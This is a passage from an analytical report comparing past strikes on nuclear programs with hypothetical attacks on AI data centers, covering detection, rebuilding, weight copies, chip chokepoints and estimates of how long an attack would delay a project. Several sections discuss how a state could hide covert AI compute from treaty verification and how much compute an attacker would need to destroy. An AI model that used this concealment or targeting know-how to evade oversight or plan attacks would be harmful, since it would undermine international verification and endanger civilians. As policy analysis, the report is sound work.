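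The peacetime raids fit this only loosely. Syria's program in 2007 was arguably more advanced than Iraq's in 1981, yet Iraq started a secret program after the raid and Syria apparently did not. The difference may have been due more to the governments than to their technology. Saddam had money and thousands of potential recruits, and he was worried about the war with Iran.

Iran since 2025 is a better test, but the result is not yet clear. The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* reported in June 2026 that Western officials thought Iran was more likely to pursue a bomb covertly than it had been before the first strikes. That would support Braut-Hegghammer, but it is a judgment about risk, and nobody has reported finding a covert bomb effort.

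### The main cases compared

The first table includes the cases from the 2011 dataset, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the main attacks on Iran since 2007. Repeated attacks in the same campaign count as one case.

| Attack | Stage of program | Damage | Estimated delay to a bomb | Target's response | What ended the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy water in Norway, 1942–44 | Reactor experiments | Months of lost production, then a lost shipment | Possibly none | Repaired the plant, then tried to move the heavy water | Germany's defeat |
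| Iran's raid on Osirak, 1980 | Unfinished reactor | Minor | Little or none | Kept inspectors out for months | 1991 war and inspections |
| Israel's raid on Osirak, 1981 | Reactor not yet running | Reactor destroyed | From none to 15 years | Secret enrichment program | 1991 war and inspections |
| Bushehr, 1984–88 | Unfinished power reactors | Heavy by late 1987 | Little or none | Finished one reactor later with Russian help | Warhead work stopped in 2003, according to US intelligence |
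| Iraq, 1991 | A few years from a bomb, or less with the crash program | Heavy at known sites | No agreed figure | Hid equipment and documents | Inspections after the war |
| Iraq, 1993 | Already ended | Equipment for electromagnetic enrichment | None | Did not restart the program | Ended in 1991 |
| Iraq, 2003 | Already ended | Government overthrown | None | None | Ended in 1991 |
| Syria, 2007 | Reactor nearly ready | Reactor destroyed | About six years | Buried the site and hid the fuel | Civil war and Assad's fall |
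| Stuxnet, about 2007–10 | Low-level enrichment | About 1,000 centrifuges | From a few weeks to two years | Replaced centrifuges and expanded | Not ended |
| Natanz explosions, 2020–21 | Enriching to 20% by 2021 | Assembly hall and possibly thousands of centrifuges | At most months | Dug deeper and enriched to 60% | Not ended |
| Iran, June 2025 | Material for about ten bombs if enriched further | All known working enrichment plants | Three to nine months | Barred inspectors from bombed sites | Not ended |
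| Iran, 2026 | Enrichment apparently stopped | A few supporting facilities | None measured | Kept its uranium, negotiated without a final deal | Not ended |

An attack counts as causing a delay if it probably pushed back the earliest possible date of a bomb by three months or more, and as causing covert acceleration if it probably led the target to start or speed up a secret effort. The classifications involve judgment, and an asterisk marks the disputed ones.

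| Most likely result | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 3 | Iraq 1991\*, Syria 2007, Iran 2025 |
| No delay | 8 | Norway\*, Osirak 1980, Bushehr, Iraq 1993\*, Iraq 2003, Stuxnet\*, Natanz 2020–21\*, Iran 2026 |
| Covert acceleration | 1 | Osirak 1981\* |

Two of the 12 attacks caused a delay, the ones on Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025. Whether another six did is disputed, so the total could be as high as eight.

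Osirak is listed under acceleration because Iraq began its secret enrichment program within months of the raid. It could also belong under delay, since Iraq took a slower route to a bomb. The effect of the 1993 attack is disputed. Fuhrmann says it significantly curtailed Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment program, but the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq did not try to revive its program after 1991, which is stronger evidence.

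The Natanz explosions are hard to classify because they broke centrifuges but also gave Iran a pretext to enrich to 60 percent, which left it closer to a bomb. The enrichment was open, so it does not count as covert acceleration.

The dispute over the 2025 strikes on Iran is about how long they delayed its nuclear program. Fortune (2025) reported that the first leaked assessment found Iran's centrifuges largely intact, but later US estimates still implied a delay of at least three months.

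Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted in 2011 that destroying Iran's enrichment plants could delay its production of bomb material by about five years, the time India took to build its second plant. They may still be right about the plants, since nobody has detected enrichment in the year and a half since the strikes. But Iran no longer needs the plants to make a bomb, because it has a stockpile of enriched uranium.

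The 12 cases involve only four programs (Germany's, Iraq's, Iran's and Syria's), which is too few to support a reliable success rate. The attacks also affected one another. Iran, Israel and the United States had all bombed Iraq's facilities before its program ended, so it is hard to say how much any one attack contributed to ending it.

### The attacks that states considered and rejected

States have also made serious plans to attack nuclear programs but did not carry them out. The table shows the main such cases in Fuhrmann's survey in which the target did not yet have the bomb.

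| Program | Who considered an attack | Why it did not happen | What became of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, early 1960s | United States | Expected military costs | First test in 1964 |
| Israel, 1967 | Egypt | Israel attacked Egypt first | Undeclared nuclear arsenal |
| South Africa, 1970s | Soviet Union | The United States would not help | Built bombs, then dismantled them |
| Pakistan, 1982–87 | India, with Israel | Fear of condemnation, among other reasons | First tests in 1998 |
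| North Korea, 1994 | United States | Expected military costs, then a diplomatic deal | First test in 2006 |

All five of these programs produced a bomb, while none of the four attacked programs has. But many programs fail without being attacked, so this is weaker evidence for attacking than it looks. By 2011, 22 countries had tried to build nuclear weapons and 10 had succeeded. Even if the 12 failures include all four attacked programs, eight of the other 18 programs, or 44 percent, failed without an attack. At that rate, the chance that all four attacked programs would have failed anyway is about 4 percent. If attackers had picked programs that each had an 80 percent chance of failing on their own, that chance would be 41 percent.

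Attackers probably picked weaker programs. Fuhrmann argues that states consider whether a strike is likely to succeed and what consequences they would face. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility and depended on foreign suppliers. China and North Korea could have retaliated on a large scale, and states strong enough to deter an attack may also be better at building bombs.

The list of rejected attacks is skewed too, because governments more often plan strikes on programs that look likely to succeed. A fairer comparison would also include programs that were too weak or too new for anyone to consider attacking.

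The choice of targets could also make attacks look less effective than they are. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) found that states were more likely to attack when they thought the target might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. Leaders of such states may be unusually determined to rebuild. This effect probably matters less than the preference for easy targets, but there are too few cases to measure either.

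The rejected attacks also show what can happen when a state accepts a rival's bomb. President Kennedy feared that nuclear weapons would make China more aggressive. China got them, but the war that might have justified a strike never happened. Pakistan's bomb program did more harm to nonproliferation, because Khan, who ran the Kahuta plant, passed centrifuge technology to Iran and North Korea. A raid in the early 1980s might have prevented some of this, but it could also have started a war between India and Pakistan. In 1984 Pakistan was itself considering strikes on Indian nuclear sites.

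The 1994 deal with North Korea kept its plutonium reactor shut down for about eight years, longer than the longest undisputed delay in the count, the one estimated for the raid on Syria. North Korea secretly worked on enrichment during part of that time and eventually got the bomb, but the deal still gained more time than most of the attacks did, and without a war.

### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

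Fuhrmann found only one attack on the nuclear facilities of a state that already had nuclear weapons. In 1991 Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, and did not come close to hitting it. Some American officials called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered bombing Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969. Libya wanted to attack Dimona after the Osirak raid but could not persuade Iraq or the Soviet Union to help.

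The attacks that caused clear delays all targeted countries that could not respond with a nuclear strike. The United States and China, which have the leading AI projects, both have nuclear weapons, so the record is seriously limited as a precedent for AI.

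## Data centers compared with enrichment plants as targets

No state is known to have attacked a data center to stop an AI project. Iran hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf in 2026 for other reasons, and those strikes are the best evidence so far of what happens to data centers in a war. The table compares Iran's enrichment plants just before the 2025 strikes with the largest AI data centers in late 2026.

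| Feature | Iran's enrichment plants | Large AI data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Three known to be operating | 99 in Epoch AI's public database |
| Electricity | Little | From under 50 to over 1,000 megawatts each |
| Depth | Fordow 80 to 90 meters, Natanz's main halls closer to the surface | Nearly all above ground |
| Time to build | Often many years | About one to four years |
| Civilian use | Reactor fuel | Banking, government, ordinary business |
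| Hazard to bystanders | Toxic uranium gas | Loss of services |
| Territory | Iran | Mostly the United States, some in third countries |
| Product | Uranium, which inspectors can count | Weights, which the owner can copy |

### Size and concentration

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images and permits. The computing equipment at the 99 sites it tracks can draw 15.7 gigawatts in all. Cooling and other overhead bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

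Which AI data center is largest keeps changing. In September 2026 it was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which could draw about 946 megawatts. By early November an Amazon-owned site in New Carlisle, Indiana, used by the AI developer Anthropic, had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch's latest figure for Colossus 2 is 1,246 megawatts. About one in five of these estimates is probably off by a factor of more than 1.4, so the exact ranking is unreliable.

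Natanz and Fordow need far less electricity than the Colossus 2 data center. Iran designed the underground halls at Natanz for about 50,000 centrifuges and Fordow for about 3,000, but each centrifuge uses very little. A plant that made enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb a year would need roughly 100 kilowatts, less than a ten-thousandth of what Colossus 2 can draw.

Israel and the United States bombed three plants and apparently ended enrichment in Iran. AI compute is more spread out. Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 8 percent of the power capacity in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Colossus 2 therefore probably has only around 4 percent of the world's total, and the five largest data centers together about an eighth.

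A single company's project is an easier target because it may depend on a few sites. But developers also rent compute from each other and from the big cloud companies, so one that lost a data center could look for replacement capacity from several suppliers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

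It is unclear whether compute will become more concentrated. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many smaller clusters of chips. If they keep improving, the biggest data centers will matter less.

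### What satellites can and cannot show

A large data center is easy to spot because it gives off so much heat that it usually needs a lot of cooling equipment outside. Epoch's analysts use this equipment to tell data centers from warehouses. Commercial satellites can also photograph the heat itself. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes such an image of a Bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, a town whose best-known mine uses 700 megawatts. Iran, in contrast, kept its Fordow enrichment plant out of public view until 2009.

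A satellite image can't show what the chips inside a data center are computing. Data centers run many jobs at once for different customers, and Epoch AI says it often does not know who uses a site or how much of it they use. Anthropic was due to start using Colossus 2 in June 2026, according to Epoch, so an attack there meant to stop SpaceXAI's project could also hit a competitor's.

Until the 2025 strikes, foreign governments could learn from inspectors what Iran's plants were producing. AI has no such inspections. An attacker would know where a data center was but might have to guess whether it was training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

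### Could a state hide one?

Researchers who study how to enforce a treaty on AI have examined whether data centers can be hidden, because a treaty would fail if a country could train powerful models in secret. AI computing power is usually measured against the H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can find most sites with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100s, a number that draws about 10 megawatts. The smaller the site, the more it looks like an ordinary building. A data center with 1,000 H100s has the same sort of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

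The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test of a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and no one was trying to hide the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the larger ones to be hard to conceal.

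Power demand is one of the main obstacles to hiding a large data center. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. They note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to generate that much power covertly. Chip energy efficiency is also improving by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, chips five years newer than the H100 could do the same computing with about 12 megawatts, close to the level at which satellite detection starts to fail.

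A secret project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would probably not win a race against projects working in the open. That much computing power would have matched the largest AI data center in the world in September 2024, but Colossus 2 now has almost 15 times as much. The secret project could still run a powerful existing model, or train one that would have been impressive two years earlier.

A bomb program is easier to hide than an AI project because it needs only a fixed amount of material, no matter how many centrifuges other countries have. The compute an AI project needs depends on its goal. A project trying to stay ahead of rivals needs more and more compute, which makes it harder to hide. But if a particular capability is dangerous enough by itself, the compute needed to reach it tends to fall as methods improve, so a project pursuing it becomes easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten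 worry about this second case.

### Rebuilding

Companies can rebuild data centers much faster than Iran can rebuild enrichment plants. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports Epoch's finding that the large sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation. Centrifuge programs took 14 years on average to reach a full-scale plant. Much of that time presumably went into learning to make centrifuges work, so a second plant is quicker, but Iran also has to get equipment past sanctions, while a cloud company can order from its usual suppliers.

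Epoch estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networking. Replacing Colossus 2 at its current size would cost about $47 billion.

A company that lost a data center might find replacement chips more easily than the money to buy them. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than the 1.5 million at Colossus 2. The computing power sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a loss of any given size gets easier to replace over time. Other buyers would still be competing for those chips, so the company might have to wait or pay more.

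### Who else an attack would hurt

Ordinary Iranians would not have noticed when the Natanz enrichment plant stopped working, whereas banks, shops and government offices depend on commercial data centers. Some of these data centers also do military work. Kahn (2026) writes in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that Pentagon networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. An attacker can therefore often find a military reason to hit a cloud data center, but will often hurt civilians by doing so.

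An attack on a data center poses less physical danger to people nearby than an attack on an enrichment plant. Enrichment plants contain uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moisture in the air to form highly toxic hydrogen fluoride. Data centers contain nothing comparable. The danger from an enrichment plant is mostly local, though, and the IAEA reported no increase in radiation outside the Iranian sites after the American bombing in June 2025. Losing a data center can interrupt services for millions of people, some of them far away.

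The biggest difference may be location. Epoch AI estimates that, since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, so bombing it would mean attacking the United States. China's publicly known sites are smaller. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 170 megawatts, but attacking it would still mean attacking a nuclear power.

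Some data centers are in third countries. Epoch AI's database includes two in Johor, Malaysia, and American companies have built others in the Gulf. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power outside China, so stopping a Chinese project could mean attacking a country that has no part in the rivalry. A government that wanted to avoid nuclear retaliation might still find these sites more tempting than those in a nuclear-armed rival's own territory. Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, attacked American-owned data centers in two small neighboring states.

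### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing and storage to other organizations. Kahn reports that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers.

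AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones, far enough apart that a fire or power failure should affect only one. The strikes took out two of the three zones in the UAE at once, which many customers' backup plans did not allow for. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that services for renting servers (EC2), storing files (S3) and running databases (DynamoDB and RDS) all failed. Three large Emirati banks reported outages, and Careem, an app used across the region for rides and food, stopped working.

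Amazon told customers to restore their systems from backups and move to other regions, such as Europe or the United States. Many did, but some banks, hospitals and government agencies had to wait because the law required them to keep their data in the country.

Christian describes the disruption as regional and global, but a few days after the strikes AP called it localized and limited. Christian's examples are nearly all from the Gulf, so AP's description seems more accurate for the rest of the world. The outage was serious for people in the UAE who could not use their bank.

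Amazon's repair estimates got steadily worse. In the first days it reported progress at the UAE sites. By the spring ceasefire, it expected repairs to take "several months," according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. On September 15 it announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the Bahrain region was also effectively offline, though most customers had restarted elsewhere. Amazon promised another update "in the coming months" but gave no date for reopening.

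Repairs were slow partly because the attacks continued. Iran hit the Bahrain site again a few weeks after the first strikes, and another strike was reported in early April. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* mentions a later attack on Bahrain, after which Iranian state media claimed the site had been "destroyed." Amazon had little reason to install expensive new servers in a building that Iran might hit again. A shortage of chips may also have slowed repairs. Construction times from Texas or Ohio are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a company could rebuild during a war.

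Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. The Iranian news agency Fars said the Bahrain strike was meant to identify the role of such sites in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities." The US military used AWS, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work, but it is not known whether the strikes affected these uses.

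These were general cloud data centers, and nobody has shown that they were training frontier models, the most advanced AI models of their time. Iran did not claim to be slowing down American AI development. The strikes show that a state will bomb a commercial data center and that the damage can last for months, but we can learn very little from them about how far such an attack would set back an AI project.

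### Moving underground

The UAE was planning a 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi, one of the largest AI projects outside the United States, and Iran had named it as a target. In September 2026, six people familiar with the project said the government was quietly revising the plan because of the war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reported that the UAE now wants a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of one campus covering ten square miles. It is also considering putting some of them underground.

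Iran responded to sabotage at Natanz by digging into a mountain. Its underground enrichment plant at Fordow stayed hidden for years, partly because a few thousand centrifuges need so little power. Burying a large data center would do more to protect it than to hide it, because it would give off as much heat below ground as above. Scher and Thiergart add that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other tunnels or bunkers.

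Splitting up the campus will probably make it more expensive, and training a single model is harder across several sites than at one. The danger of an Iranian attack may already have slowed the project without a strike. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the capacity but had not signed a lease by September, well over a year after the announcement, though the delay could have ordinary commercial reasons.

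### A stock of uranium and a file that can be copied

Iran kept its stock of enriched uranium after losing its enrichment plants. Destroying a data center likewise may not destroy the model trained there, because in both cases the product may have been moved before the attack.

The difference is that the uranium is in particular places and its quantity is limited, so an attacker could seize it or a peace agreement could require it to be diluted. If Iran lost a cylinder, it would have to run centrifuges again to replace the uranium.

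A trained model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The owner can store copies in several countries before any attack, at almost no cost, and every copy is as good as the original. An attacker who destroyed ten copies could not know whether others remained, and neither could a treaty inspector who watched the owner delete one.

Amazon's experience in the Gulf shows that backups need to be made before a data center is damaged. Customers with backups in another region could carry on, but data stored only in the damaged UAE zone was lost. An AI company with a model worth billions of dollars would have strong reason to keep a copy elsewhere. The main argument against doing so is secrecy, since each additional copy gives a thief another chance to steal the model, and a rival with the weights would have the product itself.

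The weights are useless without chips to run them on, however, and a company can't copy chips.

### Chips as the chokepoint

Chip supply fits the definition of a chokepoint much better than any data center does. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and does most of the packaging that turns them into finished AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Koopmanschap and Barten think that this concentration would make it feasible to track every new AI chip, and that no country could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips.

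China's experience shows how hard it is to replace these suppliers. The United States restricts sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, so Huawei has been building its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, Epoch estimates that it would still produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

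The closest nuclear parallel is Iraq, which lost its French-built reactor in 1981 and then turned to enrichment equipment it could make at home. China is similarly trying to make its own chips, and it has a much stronger industrial base than Iraq had.

Smugglers also evade the restrictions. Epoch estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country. The estimate doesn't count computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chips are much harder to track than highly enriched uranium because factories make millions a year and sell them to thousands of ordinary businesses.

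Cutting off a country's chip supply also leaves it with the chips it already has, which keep working for years. The country can keep running its existing models and training new ones of a similar size. It falls behind gradually as rivals add more and better chips, so a cutoff would not stop a training run that will finish in two months.

So far, governments have used this chokepoint through trade rules. A physical attack would be different because the leading AI powers depend on the same few suppliers. A country that stopped chip production in Taiwan would damage its own AI projects and much of its economy, whereas the Allies lost nothing they needed when they destroyed Germany's heavy water. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States, but neither country could avoid harm.

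## What an AI project keeps after losing data centers

An AI developer that lost half its computing power overnight would probably fall behind by two to nine months. Losing 90 percent might delay it by six months to two and a half years. The ranges are wide because nobody knows exactly how fast training methods are improving. The delays are fairly short because chips are the only essential part of the project that has to be in a data center, and factories keep making more chips.

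### What would be left

| | What weapons programs kept | What an AI project would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Iran: most of its 440 kg of 60% uranium, probably | Weights, if a copy is elsewhere |
| Raw material | Syria: 73 tonnes of natural uranium | Training data |
| People | Iraq: nearly all its scientists | Nearly all its researchers |
| Methods | Iraq: most of its documents | Code, and whatever other developers publish |
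| Other capacity | Iran: possibly a fourth enrichment plant | Other data centers, owned or rented |

A surviving copy of the weights is more useful than the uranium that Syria and Iran kept, because a trained model needs only chips to run on. NVIDIA (2026) describes running what it calls frontier-class models on eight of its DGX Spark desktop computers. Eight of these can serve only a few users, though, so a government that wanted thousands of copies working at once would still need a data center.

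Developers also save unfinished training runs, because chips often fail. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, notes that the run for Meta's Llama 3 405B model had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If an attack destroyed a data center on day 60 of a run, the developer would lose one day of work if it had a day-old copy elsewhere, or all 60 days if it kept every copy on site.

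Training data takes up more storage than weights but is still easy to move. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes an open project training a model on 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At roughly four bytes each, the tokens take up about 72 terabytes, which fits on a few dozen ordinary hard drives.

AI researchers mostly work far from the data centers they use, so a strike on a data center would harm few of them. Iraq's scientists also survived Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor, but they then had to spend years learning to enrich uranium. AI researchers would return to work they already knew as soon as they had chips. Only a separate campaign against the researchers, like Israel's against Iranian nuclear scientists, would prevent this.

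An attack can't take away methods that are already public. Iraq based its electromagnetic enrichment program on technology that the United States had published. The Marin project publishes much more, including its model design, data and results, while its training run is still going. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目* (2026), the run uses 11 racks of Nvidia chips for about three months. The leading companies keep their best methods secret, so a project with only public methods would start some way behind them.

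### Renting replacements

Iraq could not find anyone to sell it a second reactor, but AI developers rent computing power from each other all the time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, out of perhaps 16 million in operation. If OpenAI had lost all of its chips, it could have replaced them by renting about an eighth of the rest.

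Renting replacement chips quickly would be hard because other customers already use most of the chips that cloud companies rent out. Epoch AI reported that rental prices had risen about 30 percent in 2026. But a company with enough money can outbid other customers, and a government can order its country's cloud companies to make room. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent a competitor's entire Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

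The reserve of other data centers that a developer could turn to may shrink. Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and both companies' shares are growing. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, their combined share would reach about 80 percent within five years. A leading developer that lost its own data centers would then have few replacements.

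### Calculating the delay

Suppose a project's usable compute grows by a factor *g* each year and an attack destroys a fraction *f* of it. The project still has 1 − *f* of what it had. If that remainder grows at the old rate, the project is back at its earlier level after *T* years, where (1 − *f*) × *g*^*T* = 1. Solving for *T* gives the delay:

*T* = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln(*g*)

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) reports that chip sales grow by a factor of *g* = 2.5 each year. At that rate, losing half its computing capacity sets a project back about nine months, and losing 90 percent sets it back about two and a half years.

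The formula needs the growth of the total stock of chips rather than of chip sales, but the two have been close. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold over a year. The leading companies are growing faster. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling annually. At fourfold annual growth in compute, losing half would set a project back six months.

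Better methods shorten the delay further. Researchers keep finding algorithms and data that let them train an equally good model with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor *a* each year, *g* in the formula becomes 2.5 × *a*. Many analyses, including *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, have assumed that *a* is about 3. Epoch AI's more recent *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

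| Yearly gain from better methods | Delay from losing half | Delay from losing 90% | Delay from losing 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| 2× (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 5 months | 17 months | 34 months |
| 3× (older assumption) | 4 months | 14 months | 27 months |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 3 months | 9 months | 17 months |
| 50× (high end) | 2 months | 6 months | 11 months |

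Other estimates are just as uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6 but finds anything from 1 (no progress) to 50 depending on which models it uses. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly developers can match a capability others have already reached, so its figure would suit a project that was behind when the attack came, but not a leading project with nobody to catch up with.

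An attacker has to destroy nearly everything to gain much time. With the best-guess figures, losing 90 percent of its compute delays a project by about nine months, and losing nine-tenths of what remains adds only another nine months. The five largest data centers hold about an eighth of the world's AI compute. Destroying all five would set the whole industry back by less than two months even if methods stopped improving, and by about two weeks if they improved tenfold a year.

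A single company can be more exposed because much of its compute may be at one site. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had around 500,000 H100-equivalents on one campus in Indiana, and Epoch AI estimates that it had a million or more in total, so one attack could have destroyed at most about half. That loss would have delayed the company by a few months, similar to the delay that US intelligence estimated the 2025 strikes caused to Iran's nuclear program.

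### Why the real delay could be shorter or longer

The formula assumes that a project that loses 90 percent of its chips also buys 90 percent fewer new ones. But the project may have already paid for its orders. If it had planned to grow 2.5-fold in the next year and all those chips still arrived, it would return to its old level after about eight months instead of 30, even without better methods.

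A developer can also move chips from serving customers to training. If it used half its compute for each and lost half of the total, it could drop its customers and keep training at full speed. In the delay model, the customers' share is slack. Giving it up would cost the developer revenue that helps fund its next chips.

That loss of income could lengthen the delay. So could war, as Amazon's unfinished repairs in the Gulf show. If fighting cut the growth of compute to 25 percent a year and methods stopped improving, recovering from a 90 percent loss would take about ten years. Compute growth may be slowing even without a war, although Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant.

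Losing compute could also slow improvements in methods. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and some improvements only become useful in very large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in small experiments and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more compute. If most progress works like this, a project with a tenth of its former compute would gain much less than tenfold a year from better methods. Epoch AI takes the finding seriously but notes that it comes from tiny models and that better data probably also explains much of the progress.

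AI systems now do some of the research, and they run on chips in the same data centers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. A company that relied on such agents would lose some of its capacity for research along with its data center, whereas bombing the Osirak reactor did not reduce the number of Iraqi scientists.

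A delay of three months looks somewhat too short for a company that loses half its compute, since it probably could not keep improving its methods tenfold a year with half the chips. Roughly three to six months seems more likely in peacetime. In a long war the formula is of little use, because the delay would depend on whether the company could rebuild at all.

### Spreading training over many sites

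A developer that expected an attack could train its models across many data centers, so that no single strike would stop the work. This is difficult because chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. According to *Agora*, large-scale training relies on fast connections, identical chips and hardware that rarely fails for long.

Companies can avoid much of this by building their own fiber-optic links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of cable. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of the data. The sites then combine their results before starting the next step. A step takes about five seconds and combining the results takes less than a quarter of a second, so a 100-day run would take at most five days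 longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centers.

That design would solve a shortage of electricity but wouldn't necessarily survive an attack. Every site has to finish each step before any can continue, so losing one site would halt the run until engineers rearranged it.

Google researchers have developed a method that avoids this. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), several groups of chips each train their own copy of the model at their own speed. They send pieces of it to a central coordinator, which merges what has arrived without waiting for slow or missing groups. The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight groups, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional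 system that could also drop failed chips. The resulting models were about equally good.

If eight equal sites trained a model this way and an attack destroyed one, the rest of the run would take about 14 percent longer. But the largest model in the experiments had 9 billion parameters (weights), far fewer than leading models have. The simulated failures were also ordinary breakdowns, after which the chips came back. Nobody has shown that a frontier run would survive the permanent loss of a site. The method can use mixed generations of chips and add spare ones partway through a run, which would help a developer that had to rent whatever chips were available.

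Training over the ordinary internet, on chips that belong to many different people, is much further behind. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional ones. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, so they would catch up in five or six years if both trends lasted. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because volunteers and small companies probably can't gather enough chips this decade. Efficiency also falls as more participants join. Extrapolating from small experiments, Epoch AI estimates that a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute to produce an equally good model.

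Researchers have also tested many of the techniques only on small models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, cites several papers that tested models of at most 3 billion parameters, and says it remains unclear how far apart the sites in a very large run can be. Adapting an existing model is easier than training a new one. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reports a way to do this on scattered consumer chips with slow connections, more than 40 times faster than without compression. A project that lost its data centers but kept its weights could therefore keep improving its model to some extent.

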